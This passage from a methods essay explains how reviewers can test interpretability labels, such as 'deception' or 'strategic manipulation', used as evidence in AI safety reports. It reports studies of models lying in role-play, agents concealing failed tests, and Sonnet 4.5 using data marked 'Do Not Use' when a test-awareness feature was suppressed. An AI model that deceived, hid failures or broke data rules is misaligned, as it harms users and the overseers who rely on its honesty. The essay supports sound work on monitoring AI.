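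For false statements, the reviewer can go further and use sets of four. An agent reads an audit record and then sends a message that decides whether a payment goes out:

| | Message: "The audit approved it" | Message: "The audit rejected it" |
|---|---|---|
| **Record: approved** | Honest | False |
| **Record: rejected** | False | Honest |

The reviewer should count only activations from the last words of the message onwards. A feature's activation depends on the current token and the ones before it, so earlier activations cannot reflect whether the message is false. Under this rule, a feature that responds to the word "rejected" is active on one honest text and one false text, so it does not distinguish between them. A feature for contradictions in general would still pass. To catch it, the reviewer can add texts in which the agent openly corrects an outdated record.

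If a feature's activation doesn't depend on the property, it should be higher on the manipulative text in about half of the pairs where the two activations differ. The threshold for matching with two labels, 15 out of 20, therefore applies here too.

### Borrowed words and reworded cases

Near negatives that contain the label's vocabulary show whether words alone can activate the feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran a similar test on features that seemed to detect reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into the ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the features became measurably more active,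 although this count includes increases as small as a fifth of a standard deviation.

The researchers gave 248 of the remaining features to Gemini 3 Pro, which guessed what each feature detects and tried to prove that it doesn't detect reasoning. Gemini wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they would no longer activate it. A text without reasoning counted as evidence against the feature if it reached half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that value. None of the 248 features was classified as a genuine reasoning feature.

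This is a harsh standard, and even a feature with 95% sensitivity might fail it. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop after three failures of each kind, so it is evidence that failures exist but not of how common they are. A reviewer should choose the texts in advance and report the failure rate. Without the activating examples, the reviewer does not know which tokens to insert, but can try words related to the label, such as "leverage", "convince" and "without them noticing".

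Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features that follow a cue instead of a behaviour. Suppose that reasoning adds two things to the internal activity: a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part of typical size *b* that varies with the wording and is spread over *m* directions. In their simplified SAE, a sparsity penalty λ sets every coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero. Measured in standard deviations of one coefficient, this cutoff is

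u = λ√m / (2b)

If λ/(2b) is 0.3, about 55% of the varying coefficients survive when *m* is 4, but only 0.3% survive when *m* is 100. The cue is a single large coefficient, so it survives more easily. Manipulation also takes many forms, so an SAE might learn its typical phrases and lose the rest. This argument describes an idealised SAE, not the training of a real one, so it shows that this failure is plausible but not that it happens.

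### Who decides the right answers

At least three people who did not write the texts should apply the definition independently, without seeing any activations. The reviewer records every vote with a short reason and marks texts with split votes as disputed. Suppose the feature is active on 80 of 100 agreed positives, 5 of 100 agreed negatives and 16 of 20 disputed texts. Counting the disputed texts as positives leaves sensitivity at 80%, but counting them as negatives raises the share of negatives that activate the feature from 5% to 17.5%. Publishing both results shows how much they depend on how the definition is applied to the disputed texts.

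Language models can help with sorting, but they may be less reliable on a definition like the one above, which combines several conditions, one of them negated. *UNMASK* (2026) compared models' judgments with exact answers from a program. On simple properties, three models agreed with the program 97–99.5% of the time. On properties joined by "and" or containing a negation, agreement fell to 85% for the best model and 58% for the worst. Asking a model about each condition separately and combining the answers with a program would be safer.

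The right answers are hardest to settle for real transcripts, because they depend on what the model believed and intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three sources of doubt:

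- **Reflexes.** A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be following a trigger, with no aim of misleading her.
- **Role-play.** In a test from the honesty benchmark MASK, a secret agent has to report to the US president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel.
- **Changed beliefs.** When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to drop the claim. The prompt may have changed what the model treats as true, in which case the claim is not a lie.

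Smith and colleagues recommend running closely related scenarios that change what the model believes. For example, the developer could rerun a transcript after telling the agent that the user already knows about the failed test. If the agent still conceals the failure, a reflex becomes the more likely explanation. The developer would have to run these variants because they require access to the model.

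A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a stated intention to deceive, which is enough to classify the transcript as deceptive. But if the reviewer relies on such statements alone, they will count every case of unstated deception as honest, and a feature that responds to words about deceiving would score very well. The results should therefore have a separate row for transcripts with a stated intention.

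### How often features miss texts like their own examples

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without using labels. For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 short activating examples, the ten strongest and five others sampled with a preference for stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini read the examples, with the active tokens marked, and wrote ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

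They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, from Google's public Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Eight were active on none, though for three of these the reason may be that the new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature. A reviewer can avoid this problem by putting some context before those words.

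A feature might also stay silent because the new text is a poor imitation. To check this, human judges compared 102 texts with the activating examples of a feature, without knowing where each text came from:

| Source of the text | Number | Judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
| Real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
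| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The texts that didn't activate the features looked almost as good as real examples, so most of these failures come from the features. The check was small, and at least one of the researchers helped judge the texts.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, it averaged 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million. Among SAEs with the same number of features, those with more features active per token had higher sensitivity. Both patterns held after the researchers adjusted for how often features activate. They also report that sensitivity fell with size in all seven SAE variants they tested on two small models, including one designed to avoid the problems of large SAEs. That decline may be slight, since an appendix table gives averages close to 0.98 at every size for these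 variants after filtering.

The filtering by Tian and colleagues probably makes all of these figures optimistic. They left out features with fewer than 15 examples, and features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their examples. In the largest Gemma Scope SAEs, this removed 79% of the features they evaluated. A feature for strategic manipulation by an agent is likely to be rare and to need long context, so it could easily be among those removed.

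### Writing texts from the label instead

A reviewer without activating examples has to write texts from the label. When Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to their prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that some labels were too general. A low score on texts written from a label can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the feature is insensitive.

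Whether the label or the feature is at fault hardly matters for the safety claim, because either way an inactive feature is weak evidence that manipulation is absent. It does matter if the developer wants to fix the problem. The developer can run the example-based test internally and give the reviewer only the percentage of texts on which the feature is active. If the feature is active on 90% of the texts written from examples and 20% of those written from the label, the label needs rewriting. If both figures are low, a better label will not help much.

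Texts written by one language model also tend to resemble each other, so it helps to test real passages too. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 passages. They did this for the four features that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples. Too few passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three, for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, failed to activate on most of the passages that Claude rated 9 or 10. For example, the tourist attractions feature did not activate on a passage about Angkor Wat.

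Turner and colleagues found other features that were active on some of the missed passages, and concluded that one feature's sensitivity does not show how well the whole SAE captures a concept. A developer could respond by monitoring a group of features. The reviewer should then test the whole group, because it will miss fewer passages and raise more false alarms than any single feature in it.

### The four measures of FADE

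*FADE*, the framework of Puri and colleagues, has four measures, and each needs different material.

| Measure | What it compares | Can the reviewer run it on their own texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on new texts written from the label and on random natural texts | Yes |
| Responsiveness | Activations on natural texts that do and do not express the concept | Yes, if enough of the texts express it |
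| Purity | Whether the strongest activations in those natural texts all fall on the concept | Yes, but the result covers only that corpus |
| Faithfulness | How often the model writes about the concept when steered | No, because it requires control of the model |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If a is the activation on a text with the concept and b the activation on a text without it, the score is

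|2 · P(a > b) − 1|

If the text with the concept wins 90% of all comparisons, the score is 0.8. Ties should count as half a win. SAE features are inactive on most texts, so ties are common, and if they counted as losses, a feature that was inactive on every text would score 1. The reviewer should also check which group of texts activates the feature more, because the score is equally high if the feature is reliably more active on texts without the concept.

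Purity is the average precision when the texts are ranked by activation. For each text with the concept, we calculate the share of texts up to and including that one that have the concept, then average these shares. If only the first and third of four texts have the concept, purity is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Faithfulness is the largest increase in concept-related outputs under steering, as a share of the largest increase possible.

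Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 random features from each of two Gemma Scope SAEs, using their own labels and those on Neuronpedia:

| Labels | SAE size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Their own | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

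Clarity is well below responsiveness in every row. These labels described natural activating texts better than they predicted which new texts would activate the feature, and a reviewer who writes texts from a label can expect a similar drop. The larger SAE did worse on every measure, perhaps because its features are narrower and harder to describe. In a separate comparison on neurons of a Llama model, the labels with the top 10% of simulation scores had barely higher clarity than the rest and worse purity, so a good simulation score is a poor substitute for these tests.

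The evaluating model was GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 89% of ratings overall but on only 45% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as partly expressing a concept. *FADE* drops these partial cases before scoring. A safety reviewer should keep them because they will include many near negatives.

### What an alarm or a silence is worth

A test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives makes a feature look far more precise than it will be in use. Suppose a feature is active on 80% of transcripts with strategic manipulation and 2% of all others. On a balanced set, about 98% of the transcripts it flags contain manipulation. Now suppose that 1 transcript in 1,000 contains manipulation. Among 100,000 transcripts, the feature flags 80 of the 100 with manipulation and 1,998 of the 99,900 without it. Only 80 of the 2,078 flagged transcripts, or about 4%, contain manipulation.

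In general, with sensitivity *s*, false alarm rate *f* and a share *r* of true cases,

precision = s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

For half of its alarms to be correct, this feature would need a false alarm rate of about 0.08%. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 3,750 negatives with no activations. The reviewer doesn't have to write them all, because the developer can report the share of ordinary transcripts on which the feature is active. When true cases are rare, nearly all activations are false alarms, so that share is close to the false alarm rate *f*. The same arithmetic applies to a threshold at the 99th percentile, such as the one Anthropic used for Mythos Preview. If about 1% of ordinary transcripts pass it, only about 9% of alarms would be correct at this base rate, even for a feature that never misses a case, before any further filtering.

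When a report cites a feature's activity as evidence, the strength of that evidence depends on the feature's precision, so the reader needs to know how often the feature is also active in innocent transcripts of the same kind. When the evidence is that a feature was inactive, as Anthropic reported for the overly broad database query, sensitivity matters most. If a suspicious transcript has a 50% chance of being manipulative, finding the feature above inactive lowers that chance to 17%. Finding a feature with 6% sensitivity inactive, like the toy "deception" feature, provides almost no evidence because it lowers the chance only to 49%.

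A feature's silence across many transcripts can also be misleading because true cases may be rare to begin with. In the example, only 0.1% of all transcripts are true cases, so the 0.02% rate among silent transcripts is just a fivefold reduction.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma Scope features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples of a model lying, while a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The lies came from an adapted party game in which one player secretly leads a faction and benefits from denying it. All 38 models tested lied at least once. DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary and do not report how often each feature was active. The doubt about role-play also applies, since bluffing is part of the game. The features may be insensitive, or they may respond only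 to deception outside games. In either case, their inactivity was not evidence that the model was telling the truth.

### Keeping the test set secret

As in blinded matching, the developer sees every text it runs, so the reviewer should use each set of texts only once, even if the developer promises to delete it. The developer should state the feature, its label, and the activation threshold before receiving any texts.

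Writing several sets of texts together takes less work than starting again for each round. The reviewer can write three times as many texts as needed and divide them at random into three sets, keeping matched pairs, paraphrases and translations of the same scenario in the same set. The reviewer uses one set for the current review and saves another for settling disputes and the third for the next version of the model. Random division makes the sets about equally hard, so if a revised label scores 90% on the used set and 60% on a fresh one, the developer has probably fitted the label to the old texts.

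A reviewer who uses the developer's own commercial model to write or translate the texts may be sending them to the developer before the test. Publishing all the texts after the test lets others check the right answers, but the texts may then end up in the training data of later models. The reviewer could instead publish the definition, the votes and a few sample texts, and give the rest to other reviewers on request.

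When testing a label seems to require dangerous texts, as with one about malware, the reviewer can often use attacks on flaws that vendors fixed long ago, or leave out the step that makes an attack work. The judges should then confirm that the text still fits the label. If only a working example would do, the developer can take one from material it already holds and have a cleared judge assess it on site, so that the reviewer never has to create, send or store it.

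## Who should score the labels?

Counting how many examples fit a label, matching labels to passages and predicting activations all require a scorer. When the examples are private, the developer will probably want to use one of its own models. If a model from the same family wrote the labels, the scorer may make the same mistakes. Using another company's model reduces this risk less than one might expect, so the reviewer should measure its error rates before relying on it.

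### How a shared mistake raises a score

Suppose an explainer mistakes all secrecy for deception and so labels the toy feature "deception". A scorer that makes the same mistake will count "I secretly like this song" as deception, so the label's measured precision will be too high.

In detection, the scorer can't raise the score just by approving of the label, because its predictions are checked against the feature's activations. But a scorer that shares the explainer's habit will predict from the label "deception" that the feature is active on the song sentence, and it will be right. The score then shows only that the label works for readers who share that habit. A reader of a safety report who takes "deception" in its ordinary sense would predict the activations less well.

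Researchers often have the same model write a label and score it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the SAEBench procedure, in which a model writes a label from 15 passages and then uses it to predict which of 14 others activate the feature. Kim and colleagues, who built the DECODE system for diagnosing bad labels, call this a self-referential loop. They collect labels from several explainers but warn that these may agree because they share biases.

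One published criticism of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 raises the same problem about tests of behaviour. Opus 4.7, the previous model, summarised training transcripts for review and scored how well its successor followed Anthropic's written principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 and another Claude model also helped run the automated audits. According to the criticism, agreement among these models may show that they are consistent with each other without showing that their verdicts are right.

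Anthropic had conceded in the card that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, but argued that the effect was not large, citing a test of whether the judge favours work it believes Claude produced. That test can detect favouritism towards Claude's name, but not an error that both models make for the same reason. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs also tested the model, which partly answers the criticism, although they covered fewer scenarios.

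### What independence requires

A different company name is only one of four things to check.

| What should differ | What can go wrong otherwise | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The scorer prefers its own family's labels or reads them in the same way | Choose a scorer from another company |
| Training data | The scorer learned the explainer's habits from its output or from published labels | Ask what the scorer was trained on, and measure shared errors |
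| Prompt | The instructions encourage a broad reading of labels | Write the prompt, and leave out the explainer's reasoning and any earlier scores |
| Operator | Whoever runs the scorer repeats the test until the labels pass | Fix the passages, threshold and number of runs in advance |

Training data is the hardest of these to check, since companies rarely publish it and most models learn from much of the same public text. Using an independent scorer also doesn't fix a badly built test. If the passages contain cues that raise scores without the label, as Chen found, a scorer from any company can use them.

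### How often models from different companies make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models should agree more than 33% of the time. But accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than weak ones, and after controlling for accuracy, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. A Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

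Some of these "errors" may be correct. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer because the test question was flawed. A reviewer should therefore check the answer key before concluding that two scorers share a mistake.

Other studies measure models as judges, which is closer to scoring labels. If *n* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

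n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

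Newer and better judges can be more alike in their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Across the six frontier models in the study, the average error correlation between models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

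Errors were much less correlated between a frontier model and a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with an average correlation of 0.07. These open models had at most 9 billion parameters and were right only about two thirds of the time, so many of their errors were on pairs that were easy for the frontier models. A stronger open model might share more errors with frontier models.

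The effect on a review can be large. Suppose two scorers each accept 30% of wrong labels, and the reviewer passes a label only if both accept it. With error rate *f* and correlation ρ, the share of wrong labels that pass is

f² + ρ·f(1 − f)

Two independent scorers would both pass 9% of wrong labels. With a correlation of 0.07 they would both pass about 10%, and with 0.56 about 21%. At 0.56, the second scorer catches less than a third of the mistakes the first one misses.

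Discarding uncertain answers may not help much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small exploratory comparison, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in the wrong answers they shared. The correlations in these studies show that independence can't be assumed, but none of the studies used feature labels, so they don't predict how correlated a particular pair of label scorers will be.

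### Studies that swap explainers and scorers

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write labels and test the other's. They mainly studied a flaw in SAEs, in which a few unusually large values in a model's internal activity can dominate training and make the features that rebuild them appear the most important. For each of eight models, they tested the 100 features whose removal most damaged predictions and 100 random ones.

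The scorer estimated how likely each passage was to activate the feature. The result is the probability that it rates an activating passage above a silent one, so guessing gives 0.5. Some silent passages were random. The harder negatives were silent passages on which a feature with a similar direction was active. These are averages over the eight models, calculated from the published results for ordinary SAEs:

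| Features | Explainer | Scorer | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Qwen | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Random | Mistral | Qwen | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Most important | Qwen | Mistral | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Most important | Mistral | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.64 |

For random features, the choice of negatives mattered more than which model did which job. This is another reason to test safety labels against near negatives.

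Swapping the models mattered more for the most important features. In GPT-2, the score for these features against random negatives was 0.47 with Qwen's labels and 0.67 with Mistral's. The swap also affected how well a repair seemed to work, so a reviewer who saw only one arrangement could have reached a different conclusion about it. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, the GPT-2 score against harder negatives rose from 0.41 to 0.63 with Qwen as explainer but went from 0.63 to 0.62 with Mistral.

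These results can't show whether a model favours its own labels, because neither model scored its own. They also don't reveal whether the explainer or the scorer caused a difference, since both changed at once. To find out, each model has to score both sets of labels on the same passages. With invented scores:

| | Scored by model A | Scored by model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels by model A** | 0.80 | 0.72 |
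| **Labels by model B** | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The models average 0.79 when scoring their own labels and 0.73 when scoring each other's, an advantage of 0.06. This comparison cancels out any general difference in skill between the two explainers or the two scorers. If one of the models is the developer's, the advantage estimates how much an in-house score overstates what an outside reader would get from the label.

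In EleutherAI's July 2024 experiments, Llama-3 70B usually both wrote and scored the labels. EleutherAI found that the scorer's size changed detection and fuzzing scores even for the same label. Scores from scorers of different sizes correlated, though, and EleutherAI suggested that a calibration curve could convert one size's scores into another's. Llama and Claude gave similar detection scores. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, which EleutherAI treated as a sanity check because it did not regard simulation as the truth.

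More recent comparisons show moderate to good agreement:

- In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated how coherent the examples of 75 features were, without knowing which SAE each came from. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74.
- In *From Input to Output* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rechecked DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments on 250 features without seeing the original scores or reasons. The two models agreed on whether a feature passed in 87.1% of cases on one measure and 80.4% on another.
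- In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5 mini's predictions for 30 features. They matched it on 97.3% of individual predictions, but the scores for whole features had a correlation of only 0.74.

Two scorers can agree on most single passages and still differ on the scores that a report would publish. Their agreement rate also can't reveal mistakes that both of them make.

### Calibration with planted labels

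The reviewer can measure those mistakes by mixing in labels whose quality is already known. To do this, the reviewer can build artificial features, using a program or a set of agreed judgments to decide which passages count as active, so that the right label is known in advance.

| Artificial feature | Right label | Wrong label | Slightly too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | "'stop' in traffic instructions" | "the word 'stop'" |
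| Active on texts that people agreed are manipulative | "strategic manipulation" | "persuasion that the user requested" | "attempts to influence someone" |

The calibration has five steps:

1. The reviewer prepares about 100 labels of each kind, with passages in the same format as the real ones.
2. The reviewer fixes the scorer, its prompt and the score at which it accepts a label.
3. The reviewer mixes the planted labels with the real ones so that neither the scorer nor its operator can tell them apart.
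4. The scorer judges all of them.
5. The reviewer reports the acceptance rate for each kind of planted label before using the results for the real ones.

The acceptance rates can then correct the result. Suppose the scorer accepts a share *s* of right labels and *f* of wrong ones. If it accepts a share *A* of the real labels, the share π that is right is

π = (A − f) / (s − f)

If a scorer accepts 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, and it accepts 72% of a set, the estimated share of right labels in that set is (0.72 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.70. In a set of 100 labels, 70 would be right, and the scorer would accept 63 of those along with 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The correction estimates how many labels in the set are right, but it doesn't identify which 9 of the 72 accepted labels are wrong.

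The estimate is also less certain than the raw acceptance rate. With *N* real labels, and with n₁ right and n₂ wrong planted ones, its 95% margin is approximately

1.96/(s − f) × √( A(1 − A)/N + π²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/n₂ )

With 200 real labels and 100 planted ones of each kind, the margin is about 13 percentage points. It grows quickly as *s* and *f* get closer, and a scorer that accepts right and wrong labels equally often provides no information.

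Labels that are slightly too broad need their own acceptance rate because scorers are more likely to accept them than plainly wrong labels. If this scorer accepts 60% of the too-broad labels, the same 72% could come from a set in which 70% of labels are right and the rest are plainly wrong, or from one in which 40% are right and the rest are too broad. To tell these cases apart, a person would have to read a sample of the accepted labels with their examples.

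*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a real case with similar error rates. Three psychologists and a Qwen model separately judged 723 candidate features. After discussing their disagreements, the psychologists agreed that 138 were valid. Qwen kept 286, including 103 of those 138, so it accepted 75% of the valid features and 31% of the others. Because valid features were uncommon, only 36% of the features it kept were valid.

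The correction assumes that the scorer makes errors at the same rate on real labels as on planted ones. Planted features based on simple word rules would probably make the scorer look too accurate, so some should involve abstract concepts like those in the safety report. The developer's explainer should also write some of the planted labels, and people should decide which of those are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges tend to overrate weaker models, in some cases especially those from the judge's own company, and recommend calibrating each judge separately for each model it scores.

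A reviewer who uses several scorers can also use planted labels to find the mistakes they share. Low correlation between the scorers' votes does not show that they err independently. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately made a group of judges fail together, the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority vote became less reliable. Their methods for correcting shared errors needed about 100 examples with trusted answers.

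### Three ways to arrange the scoring

An independent scorer has to read the examples somewhere. The costs below are for scoring 15,000 short examples, the number needed to review 50 features. The panel's cost is for judging a sample of 1,000.

| Arrangement | Who sees the examples | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the examples to an outside scorer | The company that runs the scorer | Under $10 in model fees at July 2024 prices |
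| The developer runs an open-weight scorer that the reviewer chose | Nobody outside the developer | Under 4 hours on one graphics card |
| Three people judge a sample under confidentiality terms | The three panel members | About 17 hours of work, plus vetting and contracts |

The first two costs are calculated from EleutherAI's figures for scoring five short passages at a time, which took its Llama scorer 4.3 seconds. Scoring long agent transcripts or using a larger scorer would cost far more.

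Sending examples to an outside scorer gives the reviewer the widest choice of models but discloses the most information. The company that runs the scorer may compete with the developer, and it could learn about the developer's training tasks and see any personal data in the text. A contract can forbid the company from storing the examples or training on them, but can't prevent the examples from being disclosed to it. This arrangement suits examples from public text.

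If the developer runs an open-weight scorer on its own machines, the examples stay there and the reviewer receives only totals. Because the developer sees the scorer, the prompt and the planted labels, it should commit to its own labels before the reviewer names the scorer, and the reviewer can use the planted labels, like test texts, only once. The reviewer also needs proof of which scorer the developer ran.

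A human panel can judge whether a label would mislead an ordinary reader, and people may share fewer errors than models do. Kohli reports that human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks where nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. This comparison favours people somewhat because a human majority also defined the right answers. People also disagree sometimes, and in *From Input to Output* two annotators reached the same pass decision on 37 of 40 features.

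Using a panel means showing full examples to a few people, who can't forget what they read, and some contracts or privacy rules may forbid even that. The developer can limit the exposure by having the panel work at the developer's offices and take away only the counts. People are too slow to judge all 15,000 examples, so the panel is better used to check a random sample of the open-weight scorer's decisions. The sample should include labels the scorer accepted as well as ones it rejected, because when the scorer makes the same mistake as the explainer, it will usually accept the label.

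## Can a label be checked by its effect on the model's output?

A reviewer can also test a label by steering, without any passages that activate the feature. The developer amplifies or suppresses the feature, and a judge compares the new output with the model's normal output. This tests whether the feature affects the model's behaviour, but it gives much weaker evidence about which texts activate the feature.

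### The steering request

1. The reviewer names the feature and supplies about 20 prompts and four strengths, two that amplify the feature and two that suppress it.
2. The developer writes down what the label predicts for amplification and for suppression.
3. The developer runs each prompt without steering, with the named feature steered, and with each of 19 random features steered at the same strengths.
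4. The developer pairs each steered output with the ordinary output for the same prompt, and replaces feature names with code letters.
5. A judge reads one pair at a time and picks which of four labels best fits the change.
6. The developer reveals which feature produced each output.

The thresholds for blinded matching apply at each strength, so nine correct picks out of 20 would be better than guessing. The wrong labels should again be close to the true one. Amplifying the toy "deception" feature would probably fill the output with the word "secretly", and a judge offered the label "the word 'secretly'" would choose it over "deception".

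One feature and its controls require 1,600 steered outputs. Fifty features can share the same controls, which brings the total to 5,520.

### Why the controls have to be random features

Steering a model along a direction unrelated to a behaviour can still change that behaviour. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature cut refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. The same result from a feature labeled "compliance with harmful requests" would have seemed to confirm the label.

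Models differ in how easily random directions change their output. *Angular Steering* (2025) tested a method that rotates a model's internal activity within a plane. Rotating within a plane made of two random directions had little or no effect on five of six models but caused erratic changes in the sixth. The developer therefore has to run the controls on the model under review.

The number of controls also matters. If the named feature is no different from *k* random control features, it has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of having the largest effect, which is 9% with ten controls and 5% with 19.

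"Equal strength" can mean that the added directions have the same length or that they change the output by the same amount. Paulo and colleagues use the second meaning. They measure strength as the average of

D(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / P′(t) )

where P(t) is the ordinary probability that the next token is t, and P′(t) is its probability under steering. The result is zero if steering changes nothing. Two directions of equal length can differ greatly on this measure, so a reviewer should ask for it even if the developer matches lengths.

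### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues turned this kind of test into an automated score. A scorer reads text that the model wrote with and without steering, and the score measures how much more likely the steered text makes the label:

S = average of [ log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | ordinary text) ]

If a scorer gives the label a probability of 1% after ordinary text and 4% after steered text, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. Very strong steering can make any feature easy to describe, because the model then writes the same thing every time. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same steering strength.

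For each feature, the researchers took 40 passages that activate it and cut each one off at the first active token. The explainer received ten of these prompts, with the next tokens whose probability steering had raised most, and described what they had in common. For the other 30, the model generated up to eight more tokens with and without steering, and the scorer compared the continuations. Real SAE features scored higher than random directions, and their explanations scored higher than explanations swapped between features.

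Many features with poor activation-based scores had effects that were easy to explain. One feature that makes a model write about reputation, for example, had a detection score of only 0.6. The texts that activate such a feature may have little in common except that a certain kind of word is likely to come next.

A reviewer would have to change two parts of Paulo and colleagues' method. The prompts come from activating passages, so the reviewer would need passages from their own corpus on which the developer has reported activations. The explanations scored were written from the steering effects themselves, so the reviewer would need to substitute the developer's label. Even then, eight tokens of output are too few to show an agent concealing something, and scores were low in early layers regardless of the feature.

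### Suppressing "fake or suspicious content"

Anthropic used steering to check whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. It suppressed 14 directions that might represent this recognition, ten of them SAE features, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". Without steering, the model said it was being tested in more than 80% of responses to 100 honeypot prompts, and it never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced these statements, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random features of equal length reduced the statements less and caused no misaligned actions.

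In a separate experiment, an auditing model led Sonnet 4.5 through 50 longer scenarios. Suppressing the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects in the experiment were well outside the range for random features. In one scenario, the ordinary model refused to train on user data marked "Do Not Use". With the feature suppressed, the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

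The controls are good evidence that an arbitrary push of the same size would not produce these effects. They are weaker evidence for this particular label, because suppressing "machine-generated text" or "lessons or tests from fate or God" also made the model mention testing less. A judge who saw only that effect could not tell which feature was suppressed. The label "fraud" would also fit, since a model that is less alert to fraud may be easier to tempt. The user-data example is slight evidence against the "fraud" label because the model still recognised the violation, but it is only one transcript.

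A comparison with random features can't rule out Anthropic's own alternative explanation, that its directions combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, because random features would lack both. A reviewer could ask the developer to suppress the feature on everyday requests that involve ethics but don't normally make the model mention testing. If the model behaved worse on those requests too, the alternative explanation would be more likely.

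Anthropic also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest effects without badly degrading the output, and excluded garbled transcripts. A reviewer should have the developer fix the strengths in advance and report how many transcripts it excluded for each feature. The choice of prompts also matters, since misaligned actions stayed at zero in the scenarios about financial crimes.

Steering may push a feature far beyond its normal range, so it helps to check the model without steering too. Anthropic collected 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that did not mention testing, the activations of four features, including this one, were weak but better-than-chance predictors of misaligned actions. These features may therefore influence normal behaviour, but they explain little of its variation.

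### Amplifying "unsafe and risky code"

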